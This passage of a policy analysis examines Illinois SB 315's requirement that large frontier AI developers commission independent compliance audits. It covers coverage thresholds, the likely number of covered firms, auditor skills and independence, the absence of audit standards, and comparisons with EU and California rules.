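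Anthropic, whose revenue is far above $500 million, would still need an auditor if it trained even one model above the compute threshold, and its largest models probably exceed it. But Section 10 only requires a framework for the company's "frontier models", so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside it, however capable. Anthropic could voluntarily include its smaller models in the framework, but it is doubtful whether the audit would extend to them. A competitor that kept all of its models below the threshold would not need an auditor.

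HB 3506 would have covered more developers because it added up a developer's spending over a year. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. Training one with 3 × 10^25 operations costs about $42 million. A company that trained three of these smaller models in a year would spend about $125 million, enough for HB 3506 to apply, but none of the three would be a frontier model under SB 315.

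SB 1047 would not have covered any of the three either, since it required a single model to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost. From 2027, California's agency could have lowered the operations threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the cost threshold. Another bill published by the Illinois General Assembly covered any model that exceeded either threshold. At the prices in this example, it would have extended coverage only to models trained with more than about 7 × 10^25 operations.

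The leading companies would easily have met HB 3506's spending test. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Much of that presumably went on serving customers, but 1% of it would have met HB 3506's annual threshold. A covered company's protocol would have had to address foundation models of any size. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text of the second amendment, the protocol could exclude models that posed limited critical risks, but it had to describe how it did so, which would have let readers see and question the exclusion.

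A cost test also has problems. Because the $100 million figure was fixed, a developer could do more training without reaching it as computing gets cheaper. The bill also didn't make clear whether failed runs and small experiments counted toward the total. None of the three texts would have covered a small laboratory that trained a dangerous model for $30 million.

Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that since June the company has recommended 10^25 operations for large developers. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently. McCandlish also argued that rules should be based on what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a training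 run.

A threshold of 10^25 would cover all three models in the example above. But SB 315 gives no agency the power to change the threshold, so the legislature would have to amend the act. The emergency management agency must recommend any updates in an annual report. The first report is due on January 1, 2029, a year after the audit duty begins.

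## Are there enough qualified and independent auditors?

There are probably enough auditors for the first Illinois audits in 2028, because only about eight companies are likely to need one. But hardly any firm has both the auditing and the technical skills, so accounting firms and AI specialists will have to work together. Independence is a bigger worry than the number of auditors, since they will all be competing for the same few clients.

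Trade associations are more pessimistic. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) told Edly-Allen that "a sufficient market of qualified auditors does not yet exist", which would leave companies at risk of breaking the law. NetChoice (2026) asked Pritzker for a veto, writing that the auditing profession "lacks the infrastructure" for the job. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) also asked for a veto, citing the audits. In an earlier letter opposing a California bill, AB 1405, CCIA, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and TechCA called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said that it lacked standard procedures, rules of conduct for auditors, and the resources for complex audits (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026).

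### How many companies will need an audit

Akerman's estimate of perhaps a dozen covered companies may be a little high. *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), a client alert from the accounting firm KPMG, says that "only a few companies" may meet the thresholds now. A count could start with the seven companies whose safety policies Brundage and colleagues compare: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. All seven pass the $500 million revenue test once their affiliates' revenue is included. One or two may fall short of the 10^26 training operations test, which is harder to apply because companies rarely publish the figure.

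Others could join them. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) counted 12 companies with published safety frameworks, though some of those probably train smaller models. SB 315 also applies to models that a foreign company deploys in Illinois, so a large Chinese developer such as Alibaba could qualify. The most likely number for 2028 therefore seems to be about eight companies, with a plausible range of five to 15. KPMG thinks the number could rise quickly by 2030.

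Eight audits would not take many people. If each occupied a team of six for four months, all eight would take the equivalent of 16 people working full-time for a year. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that a thorough audit lasting several months might cost $1 million or more. At that price, the whole Illinois market would be worth roughly $8 million a year. Homewood and colleagues doubt that the largest accounting firms would find so small a market attractive, especially if a bad audit could damage their reputation.

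### Who has the skills

Homewood and colleagues rated six kinds of firm that could check whether a developer follows its safety framework. The ratings are the researchers' own judgments from May 2025.

| Type of firm | AI expertise | Risk management | Compliance reviews | Public reputation | Handling sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High | High | High |
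| AI evaluation firms | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

No kind of firm rates high on both AI expertise and compliance reviews, so Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing a Big Four accounting firm (Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC) with an evaluation firm, such as METR or Apollo Research, that tests what frontier models can do. One could hire the other as a subcontractor, or the developer could hire both. Each firm might blame the other for a mistake, but having a lead auditor sign the report, as SB 315 requires, should help with this.

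Some checks don't need technical skill. For example, an accountant could compare a test log with a release date. But few accountants could have settled the dispute over OpenAI's coding model without help.

Malackowski and Malackowski describe much the same split in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026). They expect the accounting firms to hire technical talent easily but to struggle to fit that talent into their auditing methods. The two founded an AI assurance company, AIQA Global, so they stand to gain if a new profession develops.

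Other organizations moved toward this work in 2026. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reported in January that Miles Brundage had founded AVERI to promote independent audits of frontier AI. AVERI itself adds little auditing capacity. It planned some pilot audits, but Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that "we're not trying to be the auditors exactly". KPMG's alert lists partners in its risk and compliance practice as contacts, which suggests the firm sees possible business in the new laws.

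### What the early audits have tested

Brundage and colleagues say that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, "does not yet exist", but they find some early examples. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, outside experts reviewed OpenAI's safety work before it released its gpt-oss models, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's systems. METR has since returned to Anthropic to assess how much AI is speeding up research there.

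These examples are encouraging, but an Illinois audit needs a different kind of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and count METR's sabotage review among the first audits at the lowest level. An audit at that level takes from a few weeks to a few months and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The auditor largely accepts what the company says and so cannot detect "gaps between documentation and actual practice", which an auditor under SB 315 has to look for.

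The second level would suit Illinois better. The auditor spends months gathering direct evidence and can find differences between policy and practice in the areas it examines. For example, Brundage and colleagues imagine an auditor confirming that a company followed its own release rules for a particular model. They recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading companies, but SB 315 doesn't specify a level of assurance. A developer could therefore buy a cheap audit based mostly on the developer's own documents, and the auditor might still call the audit consistent with "best practices".

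Some companies were willing to pay for such work before any law required it. Homewood and colleagues note that Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed by May 2025 to commission outside reviews of whether they followed their frameworks.

### Is there a standard to audit against?

SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". According to NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), there are "no recognized auditing standards" for frontier model safety audits. There are none for the technical subject matter, but accountants already have general standards for the process of checking things other than financial statements. These standards, which include ISAE 3000 and the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, cover matters such as planning, evidence and reporting.

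Auditors lack an agreed set of criteria for judging an AI company, and Brundage and colleagues say that nobody has produced a sufficiently detailed one. This matters less in Illinois than for the broader audits they propose, because the developer's own framework supplies most of the criteria. But auditors will still have to decide what counts as a "material" deviation. Financial auditors can express materiality as a sum of money, but no such measure exists for a deviation such as a safety test that finished two weeks late.

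The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organizations that test AI models, has published a standard called AEF-1. It covers the terms on which evaluators work, such as independence and the disclosure of conflicts of interest. An Illinois auditor could adopt it, but would still have to work out what compliance with a particular framework means.

### Can auditors stay independent with so few clients?

Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. A firm that did only Illinois audits and charged every client the same would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15%. The whole market has about eight clients, so only one such firm could meet that limit. Brundage and colleagues recognize the problem and suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could find other kinds of work. SB 315 doesn't limit the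 share of an auditor's fees that can come from one client.

The Big Four would have no trouble with such a limit, since $1 million is a tiny part of their revenue. But they also sell consulting, and a firm that helped a developer design its safety controls should not then audit those controls. KPMG warns in its alert that it may not be allowed to provide some of its services to its audit clients. With only four firms of this size, a developer might find that two or three already have conflicts.

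McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says that SB 315's ban on financial interests exempts only the audit fee, so a paid consulting contract arguably violates it. Malackowski and Malackowski write that many evaluation labs have research relationships with developers, which they call "the one arrangement the statute forbids". That seems too strong, because a lab that tests a company's models without payment may have no financial interest in the company.

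Finding independent auditors is also difficult because many experts in frontier AI own stock in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would ban lead auditors from holding shares in the company under audit but let other team members hold them if they disclose it. A stricter rule might leave too few experts to do the audits.

None of this removes the pressure to please a client, since even an auditor on a fixed fee could lose next year's contract over a harsh report. Homewood and colleagues warn that auditors who want to keep large clients may pass a company that has broken its promises, giving everyone "a false sense of security". They add that auditors have a reputation to protect. But reputation isn't always enough, as the collapse of Enron showed after its auditor had approved its accounts.

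The usual remedy is to have someone other than the developer choose or pay the auditor. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators, according to the California Assembly committee. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternative payment models by the end of 2026. SB 315 leaves the developer to choose and pay the auditor.

### Access and accountability

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That figure covers third parties in general, so it is weak evidence about auditors. Banks and cloud companies already let private firms review their security, and Anthropic holds an outside certification under ISO 27001, an information security standard. Familiar precautions against leaks include on-site reading rooms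 and records of every file an auditor opens.

Access to the models themselves is harder to arrange. The nonprofit OpenMined, working with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, has tested a system that lets an evaluator test a model while protecting both sides' secrets. The trial used only small models that were not in commercial use. This difficulty need not delay the Illinois audits, because auditors can answer most questions about compliance from records and interviews.

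AI auditors are much less accountable for bad audits than financial auditors are. A developer can sue an auditor for careless work, but it has little reason to sue over a report that was too favorable. Unlike licensed accountants, AI evaluators have no license to lose. Auditors of American public companies also answer to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal. Illinois has not created a similar body for AI auditors, although Brundage and colleagues want one with the power to revoke auditors' accreditation.

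### Can a mandate create the auditors?

Supporters of audits don't claim that the profession is mature. The Alliance for Secure AI, which backed California's SB 813, told the Assembly committee that there are "no reliable standards for who is qualified" to test advanced AI, and saw this as a reason to set them. The Secure AI Project, a separate group that helped shape SB 315, offered to support SB 813 if lawmakers amended it.

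The argument for a mandate is that audit firms will not train staff or write procedures until they expect customers. SB 315 gives them about 18 months between its signing and the start of the audit requirement. Anthropic seems to think less time would be enough, since its June proposal for a national law would require developers to engage an independent evaluator within six months of enactment. However, that evaluator would review the developer's risk report rather than audit its compliance.

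Malackowski and Malackowski offer three historical examples: the founding of Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical products, the Chicago Board of Trade's grading of grain, and the federal securities laws of 1933 and 1934. Only the last involved a government mandate, and public accountants already existed by then. The examples show that new kinds of inspection can develop quickly when someone needs them, but they don't show that a legal deadline is enough to make this happen.

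The European Union's Digital Services Act is a closer parallel. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an annual independent audit of their compliance. The European Commission named the first 19 services in April 2023. Thirteen companies ran them, so the audit market was only slightly larger than the one Illinois is likely to create. The first audit reports came out in late 2024, about two years after the EU adopted the law. Homewood and colleagues note that Big Four firms do these audits.

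That is good evidence that auditors will appear when a law requires large technology companies to hire them. But the European Commission had issued detailed audit rules more than a year before the first reports, and Illinois has not assigned any agency to write such rules. European auditors could also draw on long experience with content moderation and consumer protection, while very few people have worked on frontier AI safety.

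New York City's Local Law 144 brought auditors into the market but led to few published audits. Since July 2023 the city has required employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain an annual bias audit and post the results. Specialist firms such as BABL AI and Holistic AI offer these audits. But when Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for a study published in 2024, they found only 18 posted audits and 13 of the required notices to job applicants. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers had wide discretion to decide whether their software was covered.

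Illinois is less exposed to this problem because its emergency management agency will publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed their ownership disclosures. A missing audit by a listed company would be easy to notice. But a company could still stay off the list by claiming that none of its models passed 10^26 operations, and outsiders would find that hard to disprove.

### Would California's new laws help?

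California, by contrast, regulated auditors before requiring frontier AI audits. CIO Dive reported that Governor Newsom signed two bills together in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, and SB 813 creates a voluntary system for recognizing expert auditors.

Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the register must open by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors must list their qualifications and methods, keep records for ten years and describe the limits of each audit in their report. They may not audit their own work or assign anyone who, as an employee of the client in the previous 12 months, had a major role in what is being audited. Earlier versions also barred auditors from joining a client within a year after an audit, but the final law only bars them from seeking or accepting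 a job with the client while the audit is under way. Licensed accountants can satisfy most of the conduct rules by following their own profession's rules.

The state registers auditors but does not license them. The law sets no exam, and the state must say publicly that it does not endorse registered firms. A bad auditor can still lose its registration and be referred to the attorney general. Fees could be a barrier for small firms. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost of administering an earlier version of the bill at $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 firms covered that cost, they would pay an average of $100,000 to $200,000 each.

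AB 1405 probably would not apply to an audit done only for Illinois. It covers audits of controls that are "necessary for compliance with state law", and "state law" in a California statute most naturally means California law. Auditors must also list the California laws under which they work. But a developer might use one framework for both states, and California's SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks too. An auditor who checked that framework in 2029 could be assessing compliance with both laws and might have to register.

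AB 1405 also exempts audits required by "any other statute" that becomes operative before its "effective dates". If that phrase means January 2029, when registration becomes compulsory, the Illinois audits are exempt because they begin a year earlier. If it means January 2027, when California laws passed in 2026 normally take effect, they are not exempt. Either way, the first Illinois audits will take place in 2028, before registration is compulsory.

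California's SB 813 would not apply to Illinois audits either, because it doesn't require any company to hire an auditor. Under the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria by January 1, 2028, for designating "independent verification organizations". It must consider whether applicants have technical experts, manage conflicts of interest and remain free of the client's control. A designated firm could cite its status as evidence of the "demonstrated competence" that Illinois requires, but the criteria are due the same day Illinois's audit requirement begins, so developers will probably have to choose their first auditors before California has designated any.

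The final version of SB 813 also does less about audit standards than its sponsor intended. The June 2026 version would have created a commission to write minimum and advanced standards for AI audits. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have enough expertise and pointed to established standards organizations, which work "over many years". TechNet feared conflicting rules in different states. The legislature dropped the commission and both sets of standards, and applicants will instead propose their own methods to the agency. Both groups had earlier complained that AI auditing lacked standards, and their objections helped leave it without them.
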